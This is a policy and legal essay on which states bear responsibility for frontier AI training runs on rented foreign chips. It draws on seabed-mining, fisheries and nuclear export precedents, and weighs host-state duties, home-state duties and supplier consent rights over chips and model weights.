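Seabed mining offers a milder model, in which the state is responsible only for its own carelessness. A company that wants to mine the ocean floor beyond national waters must find a state to sponsor it. In an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said that a sponsor must make its best possible efforts to see that the miner obeys the rules, and that riskier activities demand more care. The sponsor must adopt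 laws and administrative measures for this purpose and keep them up to date. A private contract with the miner is not enough, partly because other states could not check its terms. The measures must also cover the miner's obligations after exploration has ended. An equivalent duty for AI would continue after the model had left the data center.

The miner's violations are not attributed to the sponsor, which pays only if its own failure caused the damage. ITLOS acknowledged that this leaves a gap, because if a miner causes more damage than it can pay for and its sponsor did everything required, nobody has to cover the rest. The tribunal suggested a trust fund to fill this gap. The gap could be much wider for AI, because a small lab might train a model capable of causing damage that costs many times the lab's assets.

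The seabed rules would be hard to apply to AI without a new treaty. A state does not have to sponsor a miner merely because the company is based there. Its duties arise when it chooses to sponsor one, and China has made no such choice about Alibaba's training in Malaysia.

Fishing is a closer match, because a foreign boat in another country's waters is much like a foreign tenant in another country's data center. Seven West African countries, through their joint fisheries commission, asked the tribunal about illegal fishing by foreign vessels. Stephens (2015) explains in *ITLOS Advisory Opinion* that the tribunal assigned duties to both the coastal states and the flag states, where the vessels are registered. ITLOS (2015) held, by 18 votes to 2, that a vessel's violation is not automatically the flag state's act, but that the flag state is liable if it fails to exercise due diligence. When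 a coastal state reports illegal fishing, the flag state must investigate, take any action needed and report back. Under a similar rule for computing, Malaysia could complain to China about a Chinese tenant and expect an answer.

Human rights law contains a broader version of the home state's duty. The United Nations' *General comment No. 24 (2017) on State obligations* interprets the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to health and work. Under this interpretation, states must take steps to prevent and redress violations abroad by companies they can control, especially where victims have no effective local remedy. This does not reduce the host state's own obligations. The comment is an expert committee's interpretation and does not bind states by itself. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States has only signed it, so the comment would be of little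 use against the United States if OpenAI's training in Abu Dhabi caused harm.

Without a treaty on AI, the case for home-state responsibility must rely on the general duty to prevent cross-border harm. The law of the sea convention, as ITLOS quotes it, applies that duty to pollution from "activities under their jurisdiction or control", a phrase that isn't limited to territory. A home state has jurisdiction over its companies through their nationality. But the state could reply that regulating a company is different from having jurisdiction over everything the company does abroad. The fishing opinion is the best answer to that objection, since flag states owe their duty even while their vessels are in another state's waters.

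### When both states answer

An injured state may be able to hold both the host state and the home state responsible. The 2001 Articles support this position, though less than they might seem to.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help. Knowingly providing an essential facility can qualify, and a data center might be one. But the article only covers help given to a state, so it does not apply if Malaysia hosted a model that Alibaba trained on its own account. If Beijing had directed the run, Malaysia would be responsible only if it knew the relevant circumstances, intended to assist the violation rather than just earn rent, and was itself forbidden to carry out such a run.

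Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may pursue any of them, though it can't recover more than it lost. Nauru, for example, sued Australia alone over the period when Australia, Britain and New Zealand had administered the island together. The ICJ allowed the case to go ahead. Australia then agreed to pay an amount equal to the whole claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

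Malaysia and China would more likely commit separate wrongs, Malaysia by not checking the building and China by not supervising the company. Each would answer for its own failure, and neither could reduce its responsibility by pointing to the other. In the Corfu Channel case, nobody suggested that Albania was less responsible for failing to warn of the mines because someone else had laid them.

How to divide the damages is much less clear. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) addresses cases in which several states contribute to a single, indivisible injury. The principles allow for joint and several liability, under which the victim can claim the full amount from any responsible state. They are a proposal by scholars, based partly on new readings of the law, and a reply in the same journal, *On the Benefit of Reinventing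 the Wheel* (2020), argues that they make the subject even more complicated.

Courts are a further obstacle. Nollkaemper notes in *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* that international courts become less suitable as the law makes more room for shared responsibility. The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. A claim that Malaysia had helped China break the law could fail for this reason, whatever Malaysia had done.

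The main practical objection to holding both states responsible is that each may wait for the other to act. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a $7 billion precaution would prevent it. A state that expected to pay for all the damage would face an average loss of $10 billion, so it would take the precaution. If two states expected to split the damages equally, each would face an average loss of $5 billion, and neither would spend $7 billion alone. Joint and several liability doesn't solve this, because the victim can collect only once and each state's average share stays the same.

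The objection is much weaker if the two states have different duties. The host could be required to record its large tenants and be ready to cut the power, while the home state could be required to license large runs and inspect the company's safety work. Each state would then be liable only for failing in its own duties, and the other's inaction would be no excuse. Space law holds launching states jointly liable for damage on the ground, however careful they were. The fishing opinion gives each state its own duties, which seems a better model for preventing harm.

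### A lab with three homes

The case for home-state responsibility assumes that a firm has one identifiable home. Suppose a lab is registered in Singapore and has its head office and engineers there. Its founders are Chinese citizens who live in Shanghai and hold special shares that let them choose the board. A parent company in the United States owns most of the ordinary stock. The lab rents its chips in Malaysia.

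| Test for the home state | Singapore | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lab is registered | Yes | No | No |
| Where the lab or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nationality plus effective control, as in seabed mining | Yes | Probably, through the founders' votes | Possibly, through the parent's stock |

The argument for home-state responsibility is that the home state can regulate the company, its directors, its money and its staff, but here those powers no longer belong to a single government. Singapore can inspect the lab and question its engineers, China can put pressure on the founders, and the United States can give orders to the parent company. The three would have to cooperate to control the training run as fully as China could control one by Alibaba.

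The argument from benefit has the same difficulty. Singapore gets the jobs, American shareholders get much of the profit, and the founders may take the model wherever they like. China might gain nothing from a training run that its citizens ordered.

Firms can also shop around under a rule based on nationality. A company that can move its servers from Malaysia to Thailand can also move its registration, sometimes with little more than paperwork. Shipping has long had this problem, with owners registering vessels in countries with lax rules. In seabed mining, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally holds developing countries to the same duties as rich ones. ITLOS noted that this equal treatment is consistent with the need to prevent companies from seeking out sponsoring states "of convenience". Moving several hundred researchers is harder than changing a registered address, so a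 test based on the location of the people who direct the training would be harder to evade.

The seabed rules handle companies split between states better than the other models do. If a miner has the nationality of one state but is controlled by another state or its nationals, both states must sponsor it, and they are jointly and severally liable unless the regulations provide otherwise. The same approach would make Singapore responsible for the lab, along with China or the United States, depending on who actually controlled it. Having Chinese founders would not be enough to make China responsible unless those founders had voting control.

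A host state could adopt part of this system without waiting for a treaty. Seabed miners must submit a certificate in which the sponsoring government accepts responsibility. Malaysia could bar operators from renting out chips for a frontier-scale training run until the tenant produced such a certificate from its home government. The tenant would have to establish which state was its home, and a lab that no government would vouch for could not rent the chips. Some governments might sell certificates cheaply, as some do with ship registrations, so Malaysia would also need to require one from the state whose nationals control the company.

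## The case that neither state has a duty to act

The cases against Malaysia as host state and China as home state both depend on a duty to act. The opposing view is that no such duty exists, because renting computers to a foreign company is ordinary trade. Singapore, Malaysia and China have each defended part of this view, on different grounds.

The argument has three premises: no treaty limits AI training, one country's export controls do not bind another, and a government building a data center industry is free to let it serve any customer.

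The premise about treaties is true. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't limit training. The lack of a limit helps the host state because of an old shipping case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey put a French officer on trial. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, answered that France had to find a rule forbidding it, because restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. By the same reasoning, anyone who objects to Malaysia hosting Alibaba has to find a rule that forbids it.

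Malaysia also has a lot to lose by turning customers away. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data center and cloud investment there at RM123.5 billion, or roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. It would also be odd if Malaysia had a duty to refuse tenants that Google and Microsoft were free to serve.

### What Singapore and Malaysia say they owe

Singapore has stated its position most carefully. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Singapore did "not have legal obligations to enforce the unilateral export controls of other countries" (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). In the same debate the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, explained that some 200 countries could each issue their own controls, and that Singapore is not obliged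 to enforce them all (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). Singapore does enforce controls that groups of countries have agreed on, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. In April 2026 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

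Tan also promised action against companies that use deception to evade export controls they are "subject to", which accepts that American law can apply to a company in Singapore. Singapore denies only that it has to enforce that law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong still said after the November 2026 rule that Singapore would facilitate American checks on how companies deploy the chips, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026).

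Malaysia's statements are harder to reconcile. Its trade ministry told Human Resources Online that it was neutral on unilateral sanctions but had advised companies to follow foreign export controls that apply to their business. It cited the risk of secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned party. This advice concerns commercial risk and doesn't concede any legal duty. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply with the new US restrictions.

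Two weeks later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes his comment on conditions that China might impose in turn: "This is not a matter involving the government, but private companies". Dividing companies by nationality makes legal sense, since a state may regulate its own companies abroad. But Anwar was describing factories that make chips in Malaysia, and it isn't clear how he would apply the division to an American operator with a Chinese tenant.

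### China's objection

China denies that the United States has the right to make such rules. The day after the November rule came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In a statement carried in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures.

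The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is more serious than the charge of coercion, which is weak in law. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that an American trade embargo did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. If a state may stop trading with a country altogether, it can presumably decline to sell it chips.

Neither statement covers what China would owe if a Chinese company's training run harmed other countries. One can accept everything Beijing says about American export law and still think China has to supervise Alibaba.

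### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

Both sides can cite the *Lotus* judgment. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states wide freedom to pass laws about conduct abroad. Most lawyers now expect a state that passes such laws to show a real connection to the conduct. The connection can be territory, nationality, substantial effects or, under the protective principle, a threat to the state's security or basic functions, such as forging its currency.

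The United States has a clear basis for applying its law when the operator is American or when a chip leaves the United States. Applying it is harder to justify when a Malaysian company already has the chips in Johor. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a chip can reach Malaysia without entering the United States. The Export Administration Regulations still apply because they cover certain foreign-made products derived from American technology or software. Washington argues that anyone who benefits from the technology takes it subject to American conditions. Critics reply that a chip has no nationality and that what a Malaysian company does in Malaysia is for Malaysia to regulate.

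Europe and the United States had the same argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The European Community protested that no known rule gives a state jurisdiction over people abroad because of the goods they hold. A Dutch court then ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. It found that neither nationality nor the protective principle nor effects justified the ban. Washington lifted the restrictions that November, which left the legal question open.

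The equipment in Sensor did not come from the United States, so the case is only partly a precedent for Nvidia chips. The American claim is strongest when the chips were sold on stated conditions and weakest when the conditions were added after the sale. The no-duty view does not depend on settling this dispute, because even if American law validly binds the operator, it does not oblige the Malaysian government to enforce it.

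China's own practice weakens its objection. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licenses to export certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. The measure rested on much the same theory as the American chip rules, though China suspended it for a year the following month.

### Laws that forbid compliance

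Some governments have gone beyond protest and made it illegal to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in an annex, unless the European Commission grants an exemption, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The list, which the EU updated in 2018, concerns Cuba and Iran, so the statute doesn't stop a European operator from obeying chip controls. The statute has also had limited practical effect. The French oil company Total left an Iranian gas project in 2018 despite the statute, because it could not risk losing access to American banks.

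China's version fits rented computing better. MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), issued by the Chinese commerce ministry, apply when foreign law unjustifiably stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. The procedure is as follows:

1. A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it to the ministry within 30 days.
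2. A group of government departments decides whether the foreign law is unjustified, considering international law and China's interests.
3. If it is, the ministry may issue an order forbidding compliance.
4. A Chinese company that disobeys can be fined, unless it has obtained an exemption.
5. A Chinese company that loses money because someone else complied can sue that person in a Chinese court.

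China issued its first such order only in May 2026, against American sanctions on five refineries. According to the law firm Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order bound Chinese companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreigners in China. Two weeks later China used a newer regulation, State Council Order 835, to forbid any organization or individual to assist an EU investigation of the Chinese company Nuctech. Debevoise thinks that Order 835 arguably applies outside China, which would make it another example of the long-arm jurisdiction that Beijing complains about.

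Suppose the ministry issued an order under the 2021 rules against the November chip rule, and a Malaysian operator canceled Alibaba's lease to comply with American law. The ministry could not fine the operator under the 2021 rules, because the fines apply only to Chinese parties. Alibaba might sue the operator in China, but a judgment would be of little use unless the operator had assets there. If the operator kept Alibaba as a tenant, it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. Most operators would probably comply with American law.

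### Malaysia's promise to align

The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published by the American Presidency Project, appears to contradict the no-duty view. In it, Malaysia undertakes to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. Once the agreement was in force, Malaysia could no longer claim that American export controls did not concern it.

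The agreement takes effect only after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that Johari called the agreement "null and void" in March 2026, after the US Supreme Court rejected the legal basis for the tariffs behind it, and then appeared to retreat. In July he was still promising to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

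A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must generally avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. Hosting Chinese tenants before ratification hardly defeats the purpose of an agreement that covers tariffs and many other subjects. Malaysia's promise also supports the general rule that a host has no duty to enforce another state's controls unless it accepts one, since Washington would not have needed to bargain for the promise if its controls already bound Malaysia.

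### Buyers who signed end-use declarations

Companies can accept conditions too. A buyer of controlled chips may have to declare who will use them and for what. If an operator promised not to serve companies based in China and then rented its chips to one, it could not call the lease ordinary lawful trade. This is true even if the United States had no right to regulate the operator without its consent.

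Singapore's position already allows for this. Balakrishnan told parliament that the government would act on false declarations, which it can do under Singapore's own laws. Malaysian law sometimes relies on American law more directly. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that an exporter applying for a Malaysian permit must supply a re-export license from the chips' country of origin.

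But a declaration binds the company that signed it, not the government of the country where the company operates, and it covers only the promises it contains. BIS export licenses historically carried no conditions on remote use, so many operators probably promised nothing about their tenants. The European Community also objected to such promises in 1982, arguing that a government that systematically encourages companies to submit to its export law by contract is misusing freedom of contract to get around the limits on its jurisdiction. The objection has some force when one country controls most of the supply and buyers can't realistically refuse, but it doesn't excuse a company that lies in its declaration.

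### Harm without a local offense

The duty to prevent harm is a more serious problem for the no-duty view, because it can apply without a treaty. In the Corfu Channel case, the treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the ICJ based Albania's duty to warn ships on general principles. Malaysia also couldn't defend itself by showing that Alibaba had broken no Malaysian law, because a state can't use its own law to excuse a breach of international law, and its failure to regulate may itself be the breach.

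For today's leases, defenders of the no-duty view have a good reply. No state has a right to stay ahead in AI, so if training in Johor only makes Alibaba a stronger competitor to OpenAI, Malaysia has not legally wronged the United States.

The reply fails once another government warns Malaysia, with evidence, that a model in training could help its users make biological weapons. The no-duty view is therefore a much stronger response to American export controls than to a specific safety warning.

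### If governments agreed on a limit

The argument that neither state has a duty to act depends on the premise that no treaty limits training. If Malaysia, China and the United States joined a treaty banning training runs above 10^26 operations without international approval, and Alibaba started such a run in Johor, Malaysia would have to act. Singapore would also find it hard to object to enforcing the limit, since its ministers have distinguished controls that countries impose alone from controls that they agree on together. Singapore already applies the Wassenaar control lists without being a member of the arrangement.

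The treaty's wording would determine how far China could still use its blocking rules. The 2021 rules exempt measures "provided for in treaties or international agreements to which China is a party". If the treaty allowed the United States to cut off chips to an operator that broke the limit, China could not use those rules to forbid compliance. But if the treaty left each government to enforce the limit on its own territory, an American order to a Malaysian operator would still be unilateral, and China could try to block it.

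Much of the no-duty view would still apply under a treaty that limited training runs. Malaysia could keep renting computers to Alibaba for runs below the limit, unless it had accepted some other restriction. It would owe it to the other parties to comply with the treaty, but it would not have to adopt the US list of forbidden customers.

A treaty also binds only the states that join it. If Thailand stayed out, Alibaba could move the run there, and Thailand could again say that it had not agreed to any limit. China would be in breach only if the treaty also covered what its companies did abroad. Thailand might still have a duty to prevent harm. The treaty would make that duty harder to avoid, because a limit that most other governments had accepted would be evidence that the risk was serious.

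## The case for consent rights held by the supplier state

The third position is that a state that supplies something others can't do without may attach lasting conditions to it. The supplier can refuse to sell until the buyer's government accepts its terms, so it doesn't have to wait for most governments to agree on a limit. For AI, the indispensable input is the chip. The most important conditions would be consent rights, which let the supplier state approve or refuse later transfers and uses of the chips it exported.

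Consent rights avoid the hardest disputes about the host state and the home state. Nobody has to prove that Malaysia knew about a training run or that Alibaba acted for China. The United States doesn't have to show that its law reaches a Malaysian company in Johor, because Malaysia would have accepted the conditions in exchange for the chips. Singapore says it doesn't have to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but that argument would hardly apply to an agreement it had signed.

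Consent rights work only if the buyer cannot buy elsewhere and the supplier can find out whether the buyer keeps its promises. Both conditions have caused trouble in nuclear trade, where suppliers have held consent rights for decades.

### What the United States asks of a nuclear customer

An American company can't export a reactor or its fuel until Washington has a cooperation agreement with the customer's government that meets Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer written for Congress, set out the nine conditions. For a country without nuclear weapons, they come to this:

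1. Safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping that show whether material is going into weapons, continue forever on whatever the United States supplied.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to all of the country's nuclear material, whoever supplied it.
3. Nothing supplied goes into a nuclear explosive or any other military use.
4. The United States may demand its exports back if the country sets off a nuclear device or breaks off its safeguards agreement.
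5. The country passes nothing on without American consent.
6. It keeps the material physically secure.
7. It gets approval before enriching or reprocessing the material.
8. It gets approval for how it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions cover anything the country makes or builds with sensitive American nuclear technology.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel. Both processes have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb. The seventh condition therefore covers a customer that has kept every promise and now wants to do something more dangerous with the same material.

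Even with an agreement, each nuclear export needs a license, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks much the same conditions as those in the agreement before issuing one. The law requires the government to stop exports to a country that tests a nuclear device or seriously violates its agreement, but the president can waive this requirement.

### Plutonium from someone else's uranium

In GovInfo's text of Section 123, the peaceful-use guarantee covers both what the United States supplies and any nuclear material "produced through the use of" those supplies. If a country loads its own uranium into an American reactor, the plutonium that forms in the fuel falls under the agreement because the United States supplied the reactor.

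Australia, which exports uranium but has no nuclear power plants, shows how a supplier tracks nuclear material after export. Its safeguards office, ASNO, labels exported uranium and any plutonium produced from it "Australian obligated nuclear material". Holders need Australia's consent before they transfer the material to a third country, enrich it to 20% or more, or reprocess it.

Exported uranium soon becomes impossible to identify because it mixes with indistinguishable uranium from other countries during processing. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese utility that might have Australian uranium converted to a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain.

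Governments therefore track quantities using two conventions. Under the equivalence principle, if a plant mixes 10 tonnes of Australian uranium with 30 tonnes from elsewhere, 10 tonnes of the mixture count as Australian. The plant can't substitute lower-quality material, such as depleted uranium for enriched. Under the proportionality principle, if the whole mixture goes through a reactor, a quarter of the resulting plutonium is Australian-obligated. Australian uranium enriched in the United States becomes American-obligated as well, so the holder has to satisfy both governments.

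ASNO's *Output 1.3* lists about 225,000 tonnes of Australian-obligated nuclear material worldwide at the end of 2020, most of it depleted uranium. The total included 217 tonnes of plutonium in used fuel and 1.5 tonnes of separated plutonium, all of it in the European Union and Japan. Australia notifies the receiving country of every shipment, gets a confirmation of receipt, and compares its own records with its partners' reports.

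Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* records a complaint by Friends of the Earth Sydney to a Senate inquiry that actual Australian atoms can end up in French and British weapons programs. DFAT doesn't really deny that this could happen to individual atoms, but answers that they would add nothing to the quantity or quality of the military material because an equal amount stays under safeguards. This seems right, but imported uranium can also free a country's own uranium for weapons, and no labeling system prevents that. Rented chips raise the same problem, because when Alibaba does commercial work in Johor, more chips in China are free for other uses.

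### Consent given 30 years ahead

A supplier can give consent case by case or in advance. In August 1978 Japan asked the United States for permission to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, the first request under new American procedures. The two governments handled later transfers similarly for ten years. In a revised agreement that took effect in July 1988, the United States gave two 30-year consents, one for sending Japanese spent fuel to Europe and one for returning the separated plutonium to Japan by sea. Australia has also given standing consent to reprocessing in Japan and the European Union.

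Advance consent suits a utility, which can't plan its fuel supply around a permit it may never get, but the supplier state gives up the chance to reconsider. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) emphasizes that the statute requires "prior approval", and it is at least odd to say that officials in 1988 approved a shipment that left port in 2010. The arrangement with Japan was controversial, according to Kerr and Nikitin, but Congress didn't block it.

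For newer reprocessing plants, the law adds a test called timely warning. Officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

### India

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on the written condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada disagreed, but it had not clearly ruled out peaceful explosions. Supplier countries then tightened their terms, and several formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate export conditions. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Safeguards* traces Australia's system to Canada's reaction to the test. Section 123 now forbids any nuclear explosive device, whatever the customer calls it. A chip agreement that required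 only "civilian use" would invite the same dispute, since a company can describe almost any model as civilian.

The dispute over Tarapur was about conditions the United States added after the sale. In 1963 it agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that customers in India's position had to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, objecting that Washington was rewriting a contract. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license a fuel shipment, President Carter overruled it, and the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow the shipment. Two years later the two governments agreed that France would become the new supplier.

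The United States also withheld approval for India to reprocess Tarapur's spent fuel. India argued that the United States could not keep its veto after it had stopped supplying fuel. When the agreement expired in 1993, India said that the American consent rights had expired too, but the United States disagreed. China and Russia later sold fuel for the reactors. By then the United States had lost most of its leverage, though its legal claim may have survived.

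The United States eventually changed its rules for India. Congress cleared the way for a new agreement in 2006, and in 2008 Washington persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception. Both steps drew heavy international criticism, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. India also gained the right to reprocess American-obligated material, but only in new facilities under IAEA safeguards.

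Australia held out longer over its own terms. Its nuclear agreement with India took effect in November 2015, but the two governments did not sign the arrangement for tracking the uranium until July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). CAPSS's *Securing N-Fuel Amid the India-Australia Annual Summit* attributes the delay to a disagreement over safeguards. Australia could wait because it had other customers and no reactors in India depended on its fuel.

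### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The strictest American nuclear cooperation agreement, the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, bars the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel on its territory, whoever supplied the material. If it does either, the United States can end cooperation and demand its exports back. Before the UAE could receive any American nuclear exports, it also had to bring into force the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look into undeclared sites and activities.

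A State Department spokesperson called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010, but the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to require every customer to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Vietnam's agreement the next year contained only a statement in its preamble that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on the international market.

Saudi Arabia has won much looser terms. It signed an agreement with the United States on July 22, 2026, along with a separate bilateral safeguards agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) describes a possible path to enrichment in Saudi Arabia, depending on a two-year joint study of whether it would make commercial sense. Saudi Arabia doesn't have to adopt the Additional Protocol, and the bilateral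 inspections would cover only installations under the agreement. President Trump has said that cooperation also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the agreement doesn't include that condition. As of December 3, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month.

Looser terms for one buyer can spread to others. The UAE's agreement is the strictest, but it lets the UAE ask to renegotiate if the United States offers better terms to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. The Saudi deal may therefore lead to renegotiation of the UAE's agreement.

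A respectable argument for accepting loose terms is that a customer that buys elsewhere owes the United States nothing. Daniel Poneman, then deputy energy secretary, told the Senate in 2014 that more Section 123 agreements would therefore mean stronger controls on nuclear commerce. FAS's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) quotes this testimony but notes that nuclear transfers have long-term consequences that nobody can always foresee; Iran was one of the earlier beneficiaries, before its 1979 revolution.

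### The same conditions for chips

Several authors have proposed borrowing from nuclear controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens computing power to fissile material and treats the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent for controlling it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would track their most advanced chips and follow safeguards that an international AI agency would help write.

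Consent rights belong to one supplier and can begin with a single customer, so neither proposal quite fits the term. The Section 123 conditions might be adapted to American chips in Johor as follows.

| Condition in nuclear trade | Counterpart for chips in Johor |
|---|---|
| Consent before passing material on | Consent before the operator resells chips or rents them to a foreign tenant |
| Consent before enriching or reprocessing | Consent before a training run above 10^26 operations |
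| Peaceful use only | No weapons work and no military tenants |
| Inspections and material accounts | Inspections of the building and records of who used which chips |
| Physical security | Protection of chips and model files against theft |
| Return after a violation | Return or remote shutdown of the chips |
| Same conditions on plutonium produced | Same conditions on the trained model |

The consent right over retransfer is the easiest to copy, as long as the chips physically move. American law already requires licenses for re-exports, but that duty falls on companies. Under a consent agreement, the Malaysian government would promise to prevent unapproved transfers and would break that promise if it allowed them.

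In an ordinary lease, the chips stay where they are. A close equivalent in nuclear trade is a Japanese utility sending uranium to France for enrichment and getting it back. The French centrifuges stay in place, as the chips do when Alibaba sends data to Johor and takes home a model. Nuclear suppliers can control the exchange because the uranium carries obligations. Alibaba's data and code carry no American obligations, so a chip agreement would have to define renting as a kind of transfer. The American rule of November 2026 is a partial counterpart to such an agreement because it makes some chip licenses depend on whom a data center serves, but Washington imposed it alone.

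Change of use is harder to control. Australia's consent threshold is uranium enrichment to 20%, which a sample can confirm. A threshold of 10^26 operations is just as precise but harder to verify, because chips can switch from everyday work to training without any change to the building. The United States could reduce the paperwork by consenting in advance to all work below the threshold, or to all tenants from listed countries, and reviewing only the largest runs of the remaining tenants.

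Chip rules lag furthest behind nuclear rules on inspection. ASNO reports that the IAEA can inspect Australia's research reactor on three hours' notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls assume someone can verify how buyers use the chips and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. One proposed remedy is chips that let buyers prove they are keeping to their license conditions, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues many buyers would welcome. The New Lines Institute (2026) has suggested several tiers of chip security for American cooperation with the UAE. American chip licenses for Abu Dhabi have already made AI hardware a matter between governments.

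The right of return looks easier to exercise for chips than for reactors, because a crew can unbolt a server and put it on a plane, whereas a used reactor is radioactive and part of a building. But returning the chips doesn't undo an unapproved training run, because the tenant already has the model.

According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, the Trump administration was also weighing a rule in March 2026 under which countries that wanted more than 200,000 advanced chips might have to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. A guarantee from the buyer's government would resemble a nuclear agreement, but the investment would only be part of the price of the chips.

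### Model weights as produced material

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are AI's closest equivalent to the plutonium that forms in a supplied reactor. In both cases, the customer provides the raw material, the supplier provides the equipment, and the product is more dangerous than either. If the United States can claim rights over plutonium made from Indian uranium in an American reactor, it could ask for similar rights over a model that Alibaba trains with its own data on American chips.

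The AI Diffusion Rule briefly added the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the US export control list. It also extended the control to such weights produced abroad on advanced chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the claim over weights produced abroad went untested.

A consent agreement would strengthen the claim, because the host would have accepted it. Malaysia could promise that no frontier model trained on American chips would leave the country without American consent. In nuclear trade, Australia allows its material to go only to countries that have their own agreement with Australia, so its conditions still apply wherever the material goes. China has such an agreement and has accepted supplier conditions on Australian uranium. It also has a Section 123 agreement with the United States that runs until 2045. So although China objects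 to American chip rules, it does not object to supplier conditions as such. It has given no sign, however, that it would accept any on AI models.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the comparison between enrichment and training as encouraging but imperfect, with "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation" to the release of model weights. A country that exports a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less, and the recipient can't copy it, whereas a model file can be in Johor and Hangzhou at once. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can have them, so a right to demand their return is useless.

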